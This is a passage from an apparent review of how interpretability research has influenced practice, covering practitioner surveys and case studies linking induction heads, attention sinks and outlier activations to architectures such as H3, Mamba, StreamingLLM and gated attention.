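Other respondents wanted more practical results. Of the 42 who wrote about what was missing from IA research, a quarter mentioned the lack of a unified picture. The next most common complaints were that the work isn't useful in practice, doesn't improve models and doesn't lead to action. Those who called IA unimportant raised similar concerns. A common view among them was that a good model needs only scale and performance, so IA helps people understand models but not build them. Only six people explained why they thought IA unimportant, far too few to show how widespread that view is.

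### What users of explanation methods report

Moshkovitz and colleagues, who also audited 617 explainability papers, asked people to describe a recent project in which they had used an explanation method. Srinivas, a co-author, writes in *Explainability Research Must Focus on Foundations rather than Ad hoc Methods* (2026) that the team wanted to know whether impressive applications existed out of sight, in industry or in applied sciences.

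Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 43 people and excluded nine who had used only models designed to be interpretable. Of the remaining 34, 24 were academics and six worked in industry, so the survey is weak evidence of what happens inside companies.

Feature attribution was by far the most common kind of method, used by 24 respondents (70.6%), who together named 16 different techniques. Four respondents (11.8%) had used mechanistic interpretability. Respondents most often chose a method because it was easy to implement or well documented (52.9%) or because it was popular (47.1%). Fewer chose one because rigorous research supported it (29.4%).

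Respondents could give several answers about how they had checked that the explanations were correct:

| Check | Share of the 34 |
|---|---|
| Compared explanations with expert knowledge | 44.1% |
| Ran sanity checks suited to the problem | 38.2% |
| Used a quantitative metric | 35.3% |
| Ran a user study | 11.8% |
| Didn't check, but expected them to be correct | 14.7% |
| Didn't check, and weren't sure they were correct | 8.8% |

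Comparing explanations with expert knowledge is an imperfect test, because an explanation can match what an expert knows about the problem and still misdescribe the model, which may have reached its answer in some other way.

Despite this, 44.1% said the method had helped significantly with their goals and another 32.4% said it had helped moderately. One person said it hadn't helped at all. Even with a random sample of 34 people, the true share for "helped significantly" could plausibly be anywhere from about 29% to 61%. This sample wasn't random, and Moshkovitz and colleagues warn that satisfied users may have been more willing to take part. They also cite earlier work in which practitioners were enthusiastic about explanations they misunderstood.

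Fifteen of the 34 respondents had a problem with not knowing how to check an explanation's quality. Since 26 reported significant or moderate help, at least seven must have found a method helpful without knowing how to check its explanations. How much this matters depends on the goal. If an explanation leads a developer to a real bug, fixing the bug confirms that the explanation helped. But 58.8% wanted to increase trust, and a wrong explanation can increase trust as much as a correct one.

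About half of respondents (52.9%) had aimed to debug or improve a model. The published results don't break down helpfulness by goal, so the 44.1% is not the share of people who made a model better.

Moshkovitz and colleagues are also somewhat more pessimistic about practical use than their data support. They write that 38.2% of respondents "could not integrate explanations into workflows", but those respondents had only ticked that they had encountered challenges in doing so. Srinivas's description of the respondents as "somewhat optimistic" but unable to quantify the benefits is closer to what they reported.

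### Interviews with developers

Interview results are less positive. For *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025), Dhaini, Müller and colleagues interviewed 15 people with experience explaining language-processing models, ten in industry and five at universities, between December 2023 and September 2024. Eleven said their current methods were not sufficient for their goals.

This doesn't contradict the other survey, because the two teams asked about different things and a method can help moderately but still fall short of what its user needs. Both samples are small, and Dhaini and colleagues recruited theirs from the 94 people they approached through existing contacts, referrals and searches on sites such as LinkedIn.

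All 15 interviewees had used SHAP, LIME or both. Most wanted to justify a model's outputs, for instance to reassure clients or comply with regulations, though several also used explanations for debugging. For seven, explainability had been a main requirement of their projects, particularly in areas such as finance and medicine. Such requirements influence which systems a company can sell, but not necessarily how well those systems work.

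Reviews of practice suggest such use is growing. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026) reports that studies since 2023 find practitioners adopting interpretability toolkits and, increasingly, adapting SHAP and LIME to show the features that matter most to the people they answer to. This is good evidence that explainable AI has reached the "adopted" grade in parts of industry.

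This evidence is much less informative about large language models. Dhaini and colleagues' interviewees said that their usual methods become infeasible on models that large, and most of the projects they described involved classifying text. The best-documented industrial use of explanations is therefore in systems quite different from the models that now dominate machine learning.

*Human Factors in Model Interpretability* (2020), based on interviews with 22 practitioners at 20 companies, describes interpretability as something that colleagues in different roles negotiate during a model's development. Even the data scientist who produces an explanation may therefore see only part of its effect, and may never learn, for example, that a manager dropped the model because of it.

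### Expectations of future influence

O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) asked the relative question that Mosbach and colleagues' respondent had missed, but about the future. *Expert Survey* had AI safety and security researchers rate areas from a list of 105 on two five-point scales. *Importance* was whether solving an area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, and *tractability* was whether an extra $10 million over two years would bring measurable advances. The areas were ranked by the product of their two average ratings.

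"Validating and applying interpretability methods" came 13th, with 4.38 for importance and 4.0 for tractability. Research on the mechanisms and limits of reasoning in language models scored a perfect 5 for importance but only 3.5 for tractability, which gives the same product, 17.5. Respondents apparently thought money would produce usable interpretability tools sooner than a deep understanding of how models reason.

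The ranking is fragile because it rests on few ratings. Of 515 people invited, 53 took part, and each rated only areas they knew. Eight people rated the importance of validating and applying interpretability methods, and three rated the importance of understanding reasoning. O'Brien and colleagues mainly invited people who had written key papers in each area, so many of the ratings probably came from people judging their own line of work.

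## Case study: how a finding about attention led to new language model architectures

The designers of H3, a language model layer from 2022, wrote down what they took from an interpretability paper, something survey answers and citation counts can't show. They built the layer to pass two small memory tests, and they chose those tests because of a study of attention heads that Anthropic had published earlier that year. Several later architectures build on H3 or use similar tests, and related layers now outnumber attention layers in some of the largest open models.

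### Induction heads

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) tried to explain in-context learning, defined broadly as a model's ability to use earlier tokens to better predict later ones. It attributed much of this ability to *induction heads*, attention heads that continue a pattern from earlier in the text.

Suppose a model reads the tokens A B C A and has to predict the next one. Two heads in different layers work together:

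1. In an earlier layer, a *previous-token head* copies information about each token to the position after it. The position of B now holds the information that A came before it.
2. In a later layer, the induction head compares the current token, A, with this copied information and finds a match at the position of B.
3. The head copies B from that position, which makes the model more likely to predict B.

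The rule works for any A and B, even random tokens, so the model isn't relying on a memorised list of common pairs. Implementing it normally takes two layers, because a head can't use information about the token before a position unless a head in an earlier layer has copied that information there.

Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training. They measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. In models with more than one layer, this score jumped early in training from under 0.15 to about 0.4, and induction heads formed in the same short period. (A score of 0.4 means that the model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability late in the text as near the start.)

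They then ran two experiments to see whether the heads caused the jump. In the first, they mixed each position's key with the key of the position before it, so that a single layer had the information an induction head needs. With this change, one-layer transformers developed much more in-context learning than they had before. In the second, they switched off individual heads in small models. Switching off induction heads greatly reduced in-context learning, and in small models without MLPs these heads seemed to account for almost all of it.

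The evidence for large models was weaker. Olsson and colleagues didn't switch off heads in their largest models, so the claim that induction heads produce most in-context learning in those models rests on correlation. In a 13-billion-parameter model, they found heads that copied random sequences and also matched words between English, French and German. These examples make a broader role for induction heads plausible, but they cover only a few tasks. Olsson and colleagues called their overall case "relatively strong, though not conclusive".

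### State-space models

Attention takes a lot of computation on long texts because it compares each token with every earlier one. A text of 1,000 tokens takes about 500,000 comparisons per head and a text of 2,000 tokens takes about 2 million, so doubling the length roughly quadruples the work. A transformer also has to store the keys and values of all the earlier tokens while it generates text.

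A *state-space model* (SSM) instead keeps a summary of fixed size, called the state, and updates it at each token. If *u* is the input, *x* the state and *y* the output at position *i*, then

*x*ᵢ = A*x*ᵢ₋₁ + B*u*ᵢ

*y*ᵢ = C*x*ᵢ + D*u*ᵢ

The model learns the matrices A, B, C and D in training. Each new token takes the same amount of computation however long the text is, so the computation needed to read or generate a text grows in proportion to its length. During training, when the whole text is available at once, older SSMs use an equivalent calculation that suits parallel hardware. This takes on the order of N log N steps for N tokens, compared with N² for attention.

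If the state is a single number, with A = 0.5, B = C = 1 and D = 0, each step halves the state and adds the new input. The inputs 4, 0 and 2 then produce the states 4, 2 and 3. By the third step only 1 is left of the original 4, and it would have faded at the same rate whatever it represented. Older SSMs apply the same matrices to every token, so they cannot keep a name while dropping a filler word. They did well on audio and other continuous signals but trailed transformers on language.

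### H3 and its two tests

In *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022) investigated why state space models (SSMs) trailed transformers at language modeling. They trained two-layer models on two artificial tasks. In the *induction head* task, the model reads random tokens containing a special marker, and when the marker appears again at the end, it has to produce the token that followed it the first time. In *associative recall*, the model reads letter-number pairs such as a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1, then the letter a, and has to answer 2. Fu and colleagues cite Olsson and colleagues for the argument that the ability to solve such tasks accounts for most of a transformer's in-context learning.

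| Layer | Induction head task | Associative recall |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 5.0% | 25.0% |
| S4D (older SSM) | 35.6% | 86.0% |
| Gated State Spaces (older SSM) | 6.8% | 78.0% |
| H3 | 100.0% | 99.8% |
| Attention | 100.0% | 100.0% |

From these failures Fu and colleagues inferred that the older SSMs lacked two abilities: remembering a token that follows a particular event, and comparing tokens across the text. They designed H3 to provide both. Like attention, an H3 layer computes a query Q, a key K and a value V from each token. It then combines them using two SSMs and two multiplications:

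output = Q ⊙ SSM_diag(SSM_shift(K) ⊙ V)

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying matching entries. The shift SSM holds the most recent inputs, so it can pass on the key from one position earlier. The diagonal SSM can hold a value for the rest of the text.

The table below shows how a simplified version of the mechanism processes the text "a 2 c 4 a". The correct answer at the end is 2.

| Quantity | a | 2 | c | 4 | a |
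|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K: 1 if the token is a | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Shifted K: 1 if the previous token was a | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| V: the token's number, if it has one | 0 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Shifted K × V | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Running total, kept by the diagonal SSM | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Q: 1 if the token is a | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Output: Q × running total | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The shift does the job of the previous-token head and resembles the mixed keys that Olsson and colleagues gave their one-layer transformers. The last multiplication outputs the stored value only when *a* appears again. But Fu and colleagues say they took the multiplications from linear attention, an approximation of attention that researchers had developed to reduce computation.

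To test whether solving toy tasks helps with real language, Fu and colleagues also trained models of about 125 million parameters on web text. They compared the models' *perplexity*, a measure of uncertainty about the next token, where lower is better. A perplexity of 20 is roughly the uncertainty of choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. A transformer scored 20.6.

| Main layer | No attention layers | Two attention layers |
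|---|---|---|
| Gated State Spaces | 24.0 | 19.8 |
| H3 | 21.0 | 19.6 |

Without attention, H3 trailed the transformer by 0.4 points, compared with 3.4 for the older Gated State Spaces layer. With two attention layers added, both *hybrids* beat the transformer, but H3's lead over Gated State Spaces shrank from 3.0 points to 0.2. Presumably the attention layers do the recall that Gated State Spaces can't. This weakens the case for H3 itself, since most later models that use layers like these two are hybrids, and the developers of Gated State Spaces had already combined their layer with attention before H3 appeared.

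H3 hybrids also performed well at larger sizes. A hybrid with 2.7 billion parameters had a perplexity (lower is better) of 5.4 on the Pile, a large text collection, compared with 5.7 for GPT-Neo, a transformer of the same size. A hybrid with 1.3 billion parameters generated text up to 2.4 times as fast as a comparable transformer.

### Hyena, Zoology and recall in real text

Three of H3's designers also worked on its successor. In *Hyena Hierarchy*, Poli, Massaroli and colleagues (2023) describe their design tasks as "grounded in recent work on mechanistic interpretability", citing the induction head study by Olsson and colleagues among others. They made the recall tests harder by using larger vocabularies and much longer sequences. They thought a layer that needs less computation might perform as well as attention because language models seemed to use only a small portion of attention's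 capacity, and they cite the induction head study as part of the evidence for this.

Hyena alternates multiplications with long convolutions, which are weighted sums over earlier positions. H3 is the special case with two rounds. Poli and colleagues reported that Hyena matched a transformer's perplexity at 335 million parameters with 20% less computation.

A broader comparison later that year, *Zoology* (Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues, 2023), trained 17 models on the same data and found that transformers still did better than models built on H3, Hyena and similar layers. It traced most of the difference to recall, the ability to use information from earlier in the text. For example, if "Tim Rice" occurs early in a text, a model can use it to predict "Rice" after the next "Tim". Such tokens made up 6.4% of the text but accounted for 82% of the average gap. On these tokens, a transformer with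 70 million parameters beat a Hyena model with 1.4 billion.

This was surprising because such layers had passed the recall tests. Arora and colleagues concluded that the tests were too easy. Each test text contained one question, always at the same position, and the tests used fewer than 50 different tokens. Real text often requires several recalls at varying distances, with a vocabulary of many thousands of tokens.

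Their replacement, *multi-query associative recall* (MQAR), requires a model to look up several values in the same text. For example, after the pairs A 4 B 3 C 6 F 1 E 2, a model might have to give the values for A, C, F, E and B, which are 4, 6, 1, 2 and 3. Attention solved the task perfectly with 64 activations per token at every length tested, up to 512 tokens. H3, Hyena and a similar layer called RWKV needed at least as many activations per token as there were tokens in the text.

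Arora and colleagues also tested their diagnosis by trying to repair a model. They began with a 354-million-parameter model built from simple layers without attention, then added attention to three layers in different ways:

| Model, about 360 million parameters | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| No attention | 11.01 |
| Attention at randomly chosen tokens | 12.94 |
| Attention only at tokens that occurred earlier in the text | 9.54 |
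| Attention at every token | 8.59 |
| Ordinary transformer | 9.44 |

Using attention at repeated tokens was almost enough for the model to match the transformer, while using it at random tokens made the model worse. This supports the idea that a few attention layers help so much because they improve recall. The result is better evidence for the diagnosis behind H3 than for H3's solution, since the experiment used ordinary attention.

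Zoology counts as interpretability and analysis research, but its central finding isn't mechanistic, because Arora and colleagues located the problem by comparing models' predictions on ordinary text.

### What Mamba took from induction heads

Mamba, released in December 2023, became the best-known SSM for language. Orgad and colleagues cite it as an example of interpretability guiding the design of future models. They write that induction heads provided a mechanism for in-context learning that traditional SSMs lacked, "directly influencing the design" of Mamba's selective state updates.

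*Selective* means that the update depends on the current token. Gu and Dao (2023), in *Mamba*, compute B, C and a step size from each token instead of using fixed values. In the simplest case, with a state *h* and an input *x*, the update is

*h*ₜ = (1 − *g*ₜ)*h*ₜ₋₁ + *g*ₜ*x*ₜ

where the model computes *g*, a number between 0 and 1, from the current token. If the state is 5 and the model gives a filler word *g* = 0, the state stays at 5. If *g* = 1, the new input replaces it. This removes the main weakness of the older SSMs, which treat every token alike.

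Gu and Dao say they designed this mechanism by "building on intuition based on important synthetic tasks", and they name two such tasks, induction heads and selective copying. In selective copying, a model has to reproduce certain tokens while ignoring a varying number of filler tokens between them. Adding selection to an older SSM called S4 raised its accuracy on this task from 18.3% to 97.0%. On the induction heads task, a small Mamba model trained on sequences of 256 tokens had perfect accuracy on sequences of more than a million tokens, while no other method worked beyond twice its training length.

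The Mamba paper supports the claim by Orgad and colleagues, except that "directly" is too strong. One of the two tasks that suggested a need for selection came from research on induction heads, and the other adapts an older memory test for recurrent networks. The update above is the classical gate of recurrent networks, and Gu and Dao chose some details of their mechanism to match it. The surrounding block combines H3's design with a standard MLP.

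Speed was the other obstacle. Earlier work had already let the step size vary with the input, but an SSM whose matrices change from token to token can't use the fast training calculation. Much of Mamba's contribution is an algorithm that makes such models efficient on graphics processors, which did not come from interpretability research. With 2.8 billion parameters, Mamba averaged 63.3% on a set of common-sense and reading tests, compared with 59.1% for a Pythia transformer of the same size and 61.7% for one more than twice as large.

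### Recall as a standard test

Within a year of H3, small recall tasks had become a normal part of designing layers to replace attention. The designers of Hyena and Mamba both used them, and Arora and colleagues describe associative recall as an established tool for developing architectures. The tests need little compute, since a two-layer model is enough to show that a layer lacks some ability, and they can suggest what to add. But a layer can pass an easy version of these tests and still fall short on real text, as Hyena did.

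Interpretability researchers didn't invent recall tests. Arora and colleagues trace the idea to models of associative memory from 1969 and 1982, and Fu and colleagues cite a 2016 paper for their version. Olsson and colleagues added a reason to take the tests seriously by linking simple recall to how large language models learn from context. A designer in 2021 could have run the same tests but had much less reason to expect that a design that passed them would make a better language model.

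### Layers that learn while they run

A second line of research began with an explanation of in-context learning and led to new layers. In *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (2022), Johannes von Oswald and colleagues showed that a simplified attention layer can use examples in its input to carry out a step of gradient descent, the usual method for training a network. When they trained transformers on simple regression problems, the models behaved much as this account predicts.

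Von Oswald and others then built the idea into the layers of MesaNet (2025). Each layer fits a small regression model to the tokens read so far. At every new token, it updates that model to nearly the best possible fit, rather than taking a single step toward it. Models of about a billion parameters reached lower perplexity than earlier recurrent designs but needed more computation to run. The link between the finding and the design is easy to document because some of the same people worked on both.

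A more widely used layer, Gated DeltaNet, has a similar interpretation. Ordinary linear attention stores each pair of a key *k* and a value *v* by adding their product to a matrix S. If the text first pairs a with 3 and later with 5, looking up a returns 8. Gated DeltaNet corrects the stored value instead. Leaving out a gate that lets old information fade, the update is

Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + β*k*ₜ(*v*ₜ − Sₜ₋₁ᵀ*k*ₜ)ᵀ

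The part in brackets is the new value minus the stored one, and β sets how much of that difference to correct. In the example, with *k* = 1 and β = 1, the layer adds 5 − 3 = 2 to the stored 3, so looking up *a* returns 5. The update is one step of gradient descent on the squared error of the lookup, which is how *HydraHead* (2026) describes the layer.

The resemblance doesn't prove that von Oswald's analysis led to Gated DeltaNet. The correction rule, the delta rule, dates from 1960, and Imanol Schlag and colleagues had applied it to linear attention in 2021, before the work on in-context learning as gradient descent. Of the two architectures, only MesaNet is a clear case of inspiration.

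### Models released in 2025 and 2026

Hybrids are now common among open models, whose weights anyone can download. Interconnects' *Olmo Hybrid and future LLM architectures* lists Qwen 3.5, Kimi Linear, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano and IBM's Granite 4, and starts its history of hybrids in December 2023 with Mamba and Striped Hyena, a Hyena hybrid. A catalogue of open models, *attention mechanism distribution*, lists 15 that pair attention with linear-attention or closely related layers, and seven that use Mamba-type or similar recurrent layers.

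These models differ in how closely they descend from H3. The Nemotron 3 models are the clearest descendants. According to *hybrid attention*, a guide to such designs, they use layers from Mamba-2, the successor to Mamba. The largest of them have 550 billion parameters. Qwen 3.5 instead uses Gated DeltaNet and keeps ordinary attention in a minority of its layers.

The strongest evidence that such layers work at scale is Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026. Kimi's announcement describes a model with 2.8 trillion parameters built on Kimi Delta Attention, a refinement of Gated DeltaNet. *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* (Raschka, 2026) calls it essentially a scaled-up production version of the earlier Kimi Linear. *Kimi K3部署能力突破英伟达生态，完成45纳米推理芯片原型设计* (吕, 2026) reports that K3 ranked fourth in the world on one index of model ability, and that its developers placed it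 slightly behind two closed models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

Other labs have adopted Kimi's design. In GLM-5.3-Flash, 34 of the 45 layers appear to use Kimi's layer, according to 李 (2026), in *Kimi 和 DeepSeek，为什么出现在同一张模型架构图里？*. Adoption in closed models is less clear because their developers generally don't publish the architectures. Some developers of open models, including DeepSeek, don't use hybrids and instead reduce computation with *sparse attention*, which compares each token with only a selection of earlier ones.

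Few developers have dropped attention entirely, because a fixed-size state can hold only limited information. *FG²-GDN* (2026) gives this reason for using one attention layer for every three linear ones, a ratio that follows earlier hybrids. This agrees with Arora and colleagues' finding that a few attention layers are enough to restore recall.

A component like H3's shift also survives in *Gated DeltaNet-2* (2026), which passes queries, keys and values through a short convolution that mixes each token with the few before it. But Gu and Dao describe H3's shift as a standard local convolution, so later designers could have found the same component without H3.

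### The dispute over H3

In 2023, readers of an online AI safety forum argued over what H3 showed. Some saw it as the first real example of interpretability research making AI more capable, which people had worried about mostly in theory. H3's designers had credited the work on induction heads, the new layer could handle longer texts with less computation, and Hyena had already built on it. The argument was part of a wider debate over whether to withhold interpretability results.

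The other side accepted that interpretability had inspired H3 but argued that this mattered little. One participant wrote that researchers had credited interpretability for improvements before, but that none of these improvements was known to have contributed to a state-of-the-art model or to have kept its advantage as models grew. This participant cited the "bitter lesson", the observation that general methods with more computing power tend to beat hand-designed structure. A few architectural changes, such as layer normalisation, had lasted, but they were exceptions.

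The sceptics were right about the leading models of 2023. But later releases contradict the broader argument that such designs don't work at large scale. K3 uses a related layer at 2.8 trillion parameters and comes close to the best closed models. It is weak evidence of interpretability's influence, though, because the main ideas in its layer (linear attention, the delta rule and gates) predate the study of induction heads. Nemotron 3 is better evidence, because it uses the successor to Mamba. Mamba took part of its design from H3 and some of its motivation from induction heads.

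On this reference's scale, the finding about induction heads was *inspiring* for H3 and Hyena, according to their designers, and partly so for Mamba. It also counts as *adopted* because of the recall tests and, less directly, Nemotron's Mamba-2 layers. Both grades can be credited to mechanistic interpretability, even strictly defined, because Olsson and colleagues studied the internals of their models and intervened on them.

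The evidence doesn't show that the finding about induction heads was needed to develop these architectures. Recall tests and gates were older than the work on induction heads, and developers had combined SSMs with attention before H3. Other groups designed RWKV and RetNet by modifying linear attention. Arora and colleagues found the recall problem in real text by comparing predictions, which researchers could have done without knowing about induction heads. The work on induction heads probably saved time for a small, closely connected group (Tri Dao worked on H3, Hyena and Mamba), but someone would most likely have identified recall as the weak point anyway.

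## Case studies: oddities inside models that led to design changes

H3's design started from a published account of how transformers learn from context. Other design changes began when someone noticed something odd inside a model, such as a badly shaped filter or a number thousands of times larger than its neighbours. Four such changes have made it into well-known models or the software that runs them. It is often hard to say whether the people who noticed the oddities were doing interpretability research or debugging.

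### Filters in an early image network

In 2012, the neural network AlexNet set a record on ImageNet, a test in which programs sort photographs into 1,000 categories. Nobody could explain why it worked so well. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) wrote that without an explanation, building better models came down to trial and error.

AlexNet's first layer slides small filters across the image, and each filter responds to a simple pattern such as an edge. The filters cover 11×11 pixels and move four pixels at a time, a distance called the *stride*. Zeiler and Fergus built a tool that runs the network backwards to produce a picture of the pattern that caused a filter's activation. It keeps that activation, sets the others in the layer to zero, and reverses each operation in turn until it reaches the pixels.

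The pictures showed two faults. The first-layer filters responded to very fine and very coarse patterns but to little in between. The second layer had *aliasing*, false patterns that appear when a program samples an image too coarsely. For example, if an image has a stripe every five pixels and a program samples only every fourth pixel, it catches the stripes at pixels 0 and 20 but misses the ones in between, so the stripes seem to be 20 pixels apart.

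Zeiler and Fergus shrank the filters to 7×7 pixels and halved the stride to two. They measured how often the correct category was missing from a network's top five guesses:

| Network | Top-five error |
|---|---|
| Their copy of AlexNet | 18.1% |
| Smaller filters and stride | 16.5% |
| The same, with larger middle layers | 16.0% |

The first improvement isn't entirely due to the visualisations, because the new network also had denser connections between some later layers. The second came from trying different layer sizes. Zeiler and Fergus combined six networks to reach an error rate of 14.8% on the test images. This was the best published result at the time, though entrants in the 2013 competition soon beat it.

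This finding was *inspiring* by its discoverers' account, and they *adopted* it in their own network. The new settings may also have lasted, since ResNet, a widely used image network from 2015, also starts with 7×7 filters and a stride of two. But the finding was hardly *needed*, because anyone could have tried a few filter sizes without it.

### Extreme activations and 8-bit storage

In 2021, Olga Kovaleva and colleagues reported that a few dimensions of BERT, an early transformer from Google, had extreme values. (A dimension is one position in the list of numbers that a model keeps for each token.) Disabling those dimensions badly damaged the model. The study was interpretability research, since its purpose was to explain BERT.

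Extreme values also make it harder to reduce the memory and time a model needs to run. Developers usually store activations as 16-bit numbers. Converting them to 8-bit integers, known as *quantization*, reduces both, but an 8-bit integer has only 256 possible values. A simple method is to divide the largest activation by 127 and round each activation to the nearest multiple of the result.

When activations are stored in 8 bits with a single scale, one huge activation makes the rounding coarse for all the others. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) examined about 40,000 activations at one point inside LLaMA2-7B, a language model from Meta. The largest was 2,622 and the median was 0.2. The step between storable values would be 2,622 ÷ 127, or about 20.6, so every activation below 10.3 would be rounded to zero. The hundredth largest activation was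 10.6, so only about a hundred of the 40,000 would remain nonzero.

Two methods from 2022 deal with this. LLM.int8(), by Tim Dettmers and colleagues, keeps the few extreme dimensions in 16 bits and stores the rest in 8. SmoothQuant, by Guangxuan Xiao and colleagues, divides each extreme dimension by a factor and multiplies the matching weights by it, which leaves the product unchanged.

Suppose a layer multiplies the activations 0.2, −0.5 and 60 by the weights 2, 1 and 0.1 and adds up the results. The exact answer is 0.4 − 0.5 + 6 = 5.9. In the table, SmoothQuant uses a factor of 20, dividing the activation 60 by it to get 3 and multiplying the matching weight by it to get 2. The weights are not rounded.

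| Method | 0.2 becomes | −0.5 becomes | 60 becomes | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One 8-bit scale | 0 | −0.47 | 60 | 5.53 |
| LLM.int8() | 0.20 | −0.50 | 60 (in 16 bits) | 5.90 |
| SmoothQuant | 0.19 | −0.50 | 3 | 5.88 |

In a real layer, the sum has thousands of small terms, and losing most of them does far more damage. Both methods let developers run large models in 8 bits with little loss of accuracy, and both are available in widely used open-source software.

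Neither method seems to have come from interpretability research. Dettmers and colleagues cite the BERT study as earlier work on outliers, but they were working on quantization and found the outliers themselves. They chose their detection thresholds so that the smallest model, with 125 million parameters, had exactly one outlier. They also repeated the analysis on models trained with three software frameworks, to check whether a bug had caused the outliers. SmoothQuant builds on their description of these outliers.

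The BERT finding therefore counts as *acknowledged*. The discovery of outliers by Dettmers and colleagues clearly counts as *adopted*, and a discovery like it was probably *needed* for accurate 8-bit storage in very large models. It didn't have to come from interpretability researchers, though, because anyone who tried to quantize such a model would have run into the errors and looked for their source.

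"Outlier" also covers more than one phenomenon. The outliers in LLM.int8() are dimensions with large values at many tokens, while the *massive activations* that Sun and colleagues studied occur at only a few tokens. In two LLaMA2 models, the two kinds had no dimensions in common. Both make rounding coarser, and massive activations can cause problems even at 16-bit precision. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) reports that activations in Google's Gemma-3 exceeded the largest number that a common 16-bit format can hold, about 65,500, and became infinities.

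### Why attention collects on the first token

LLM.int8() and SmoothQuant work around the extreme values without removing their cause. One explanation begins with *softmax*, the function that turns an attention head's scores *z* into weights:

weight of token *i* = exp(*z*ᵢ) ÷ [exp(*z*₁) + exp(*z*₂) + … + exp(*z*ₙ)]

The attention weights always sum to one, even when no earlier token is relevant. Suppose a head reads three tokens with the values 0, 6 and 3, none of which helps predict the next word. Ideally the head would add nothing, but if all three scores are equal, each weight is 1/3 and the head outputs 3. Lowering all the scores by the same amount doesn't change the output, because the weights depend only on the differences between scores.

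But if the first token scores 5 and the others score 0, the first token's weight is 0.987 and the output falls to 0.06. The first token then acts as an *attention sink*, receiving most of the attention but contributing almost nothing to the output. It can do this because every later token can attend to it.

Researchers who studied BERT noticed this behaviour in 2019. Many heads put nearly all their attention on separator tokens and punctuation, and two groups, led by Kevin Clark and Olga Kovaleva, suggested that these heads were in effect doing nothing. Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort (2023), in *Quantizable Transformers*, found the same pattern while studying quantization at Qualcomm, a chip company. They proposed that it causes the extreme activations:

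1. To output almost nothing, a head puts nearly all its weight on an uninformative token with a small value.
2. Softmax never produces an exact zero, so this takes a very large gap between scores.
3. Each layer rescales its activations, which shrinks extreme values. An earlier layer therefore has to produce an enormous activation for the gap to survive.
4. Because the unwanted weights never quite reach zero, training keeps pushing the activation higher.

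In BERT, more than 97% of the outliers did occur at separators, full stops and commas. Bondarenko and colleagues also tested the explanation by training BERT with a clipped softmax, which can output exact zeros. Converting an ordinary BERT to 8 bits raised its perplexity (lower is better) from 4.49 to 1,294. With the clipped softmax, it rose only from 4.41 to 4.55. This is good evidence for the explanation, at least in a model with 109 million parameters.

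In the 2023 blog post *Attention is off by one*, Evan Miller proposed the simpler remedy of adding 1 to the denominator of the softmax formula. If all three tokens in the example now score −5, their weights total only 2% and the output is again about 0.06, this time without a sink.

### StreamingLLM

The sinks got their name from work on a different engineering problem. During a long conversation, a chatbot has to store keys and values for all earlier tokens, and it eventually runs out of memory. Keeping only the most recent tokens saves memory, but models break down as soon as the first few tokens are gone. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) investigated why in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*.

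| Tokens that Llama-2-13B keeps | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| 1,024 most recent | 5,158 |
| First 4 and 1,020 most recent | 5.40 |
| 4 line breaks in place of the first 4, and 1,020 most recent | 5.60 |

Line breaks worked almost as well as the original words, so the position of these tokens must matter more than their meaning. The softmax example shows why. Without the first token, the other two get weights of 0.5 each and the head outputs 4.5 instead of 0.06. Similar errors in many heads at once are enough to ruin the prediction.

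The remedy, StreamingLLM, keeps the first four tokens permanently. It needs no retraining, and models remained stable over texts of 4 million tokens. It was up to 22.2 times as fast as the only alternative of acceptable quality, which recomputes the keys and values of the recent tokens at every step. However, it doesn't give a model a longer memory, and accuracy fell to zero when the answer to a question lay outside the stored tokens.

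Xiao and colleagues list NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM and Hugging Face's Transformers among the software packages that include StreamingLLM. The method works by preserving attention sinks, so its adoption is an unusually direct use of their discovery. But Xiao and colleagues discovered the sinks while trying to fix a system that didn't work. Xiao was also the first author of SmoothQuant, and the StreamingLLM paper relates the sinks to earlier findings about quantization outliers.

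### Massive activations and gates

Sun and colleagues studied the same phenomenon with a more scientific aim, to understand how language models work internally. In LLaMA2-7B, they found at most four massive activations in a text, on the first token and the first full stop or line break. Setting these to zero cut average accuracy on five tests from 69% to 37%. Setting them to their average values changed almost nothing, so the activations act as constants that don't depend on the text.

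Attention concentrates on the tokens that carry these massive activations, and those tokens then add nearly the same amount to the attention output at every position in the text. Sun and colleagues reasoned that the model needs this constant and has nowhere else to store it. They trained a small GPT-2 with an extra learned key and value in each attention head. The massive activations disappeared, which supported the explanation, but performance stayed the same.

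Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, did produce better models. The team, mostly at Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models, multiplied each head's output *Y* by a *gate*, a set of numbers between 0 and 1 computed from the current token's activations *X*:

*Y*′ = *Y* ⊙ sigmoid(*XW*)

Here *W* is a learned matrix, and the sigmoid function squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. A head can now output nothing by closing its gate, and no longer needs a sink. Bondarenko and colleagues had proposed a similar gate in 2023 and tested it on small models. Qiu and colleagues compared over 30 variants, mainly in models with 15 billion parameters:

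| Gate | Attention on first token | Largest activation (average over layers) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 1,053 | 6.026 |
| On each head's output | 4.8% | 94 | 5.761 |
| On the output, shared by all heads | 30.1% | 286 | 5.801 |
| On the values | 29.7% | 125 | 5.820 |
| On each head's output, never below 0.5 | 45.1% | 892 | 5.900 |

The best gate also raised the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 58.8 to 60.8, and made training more stable. It slowed the model by less than 2%.

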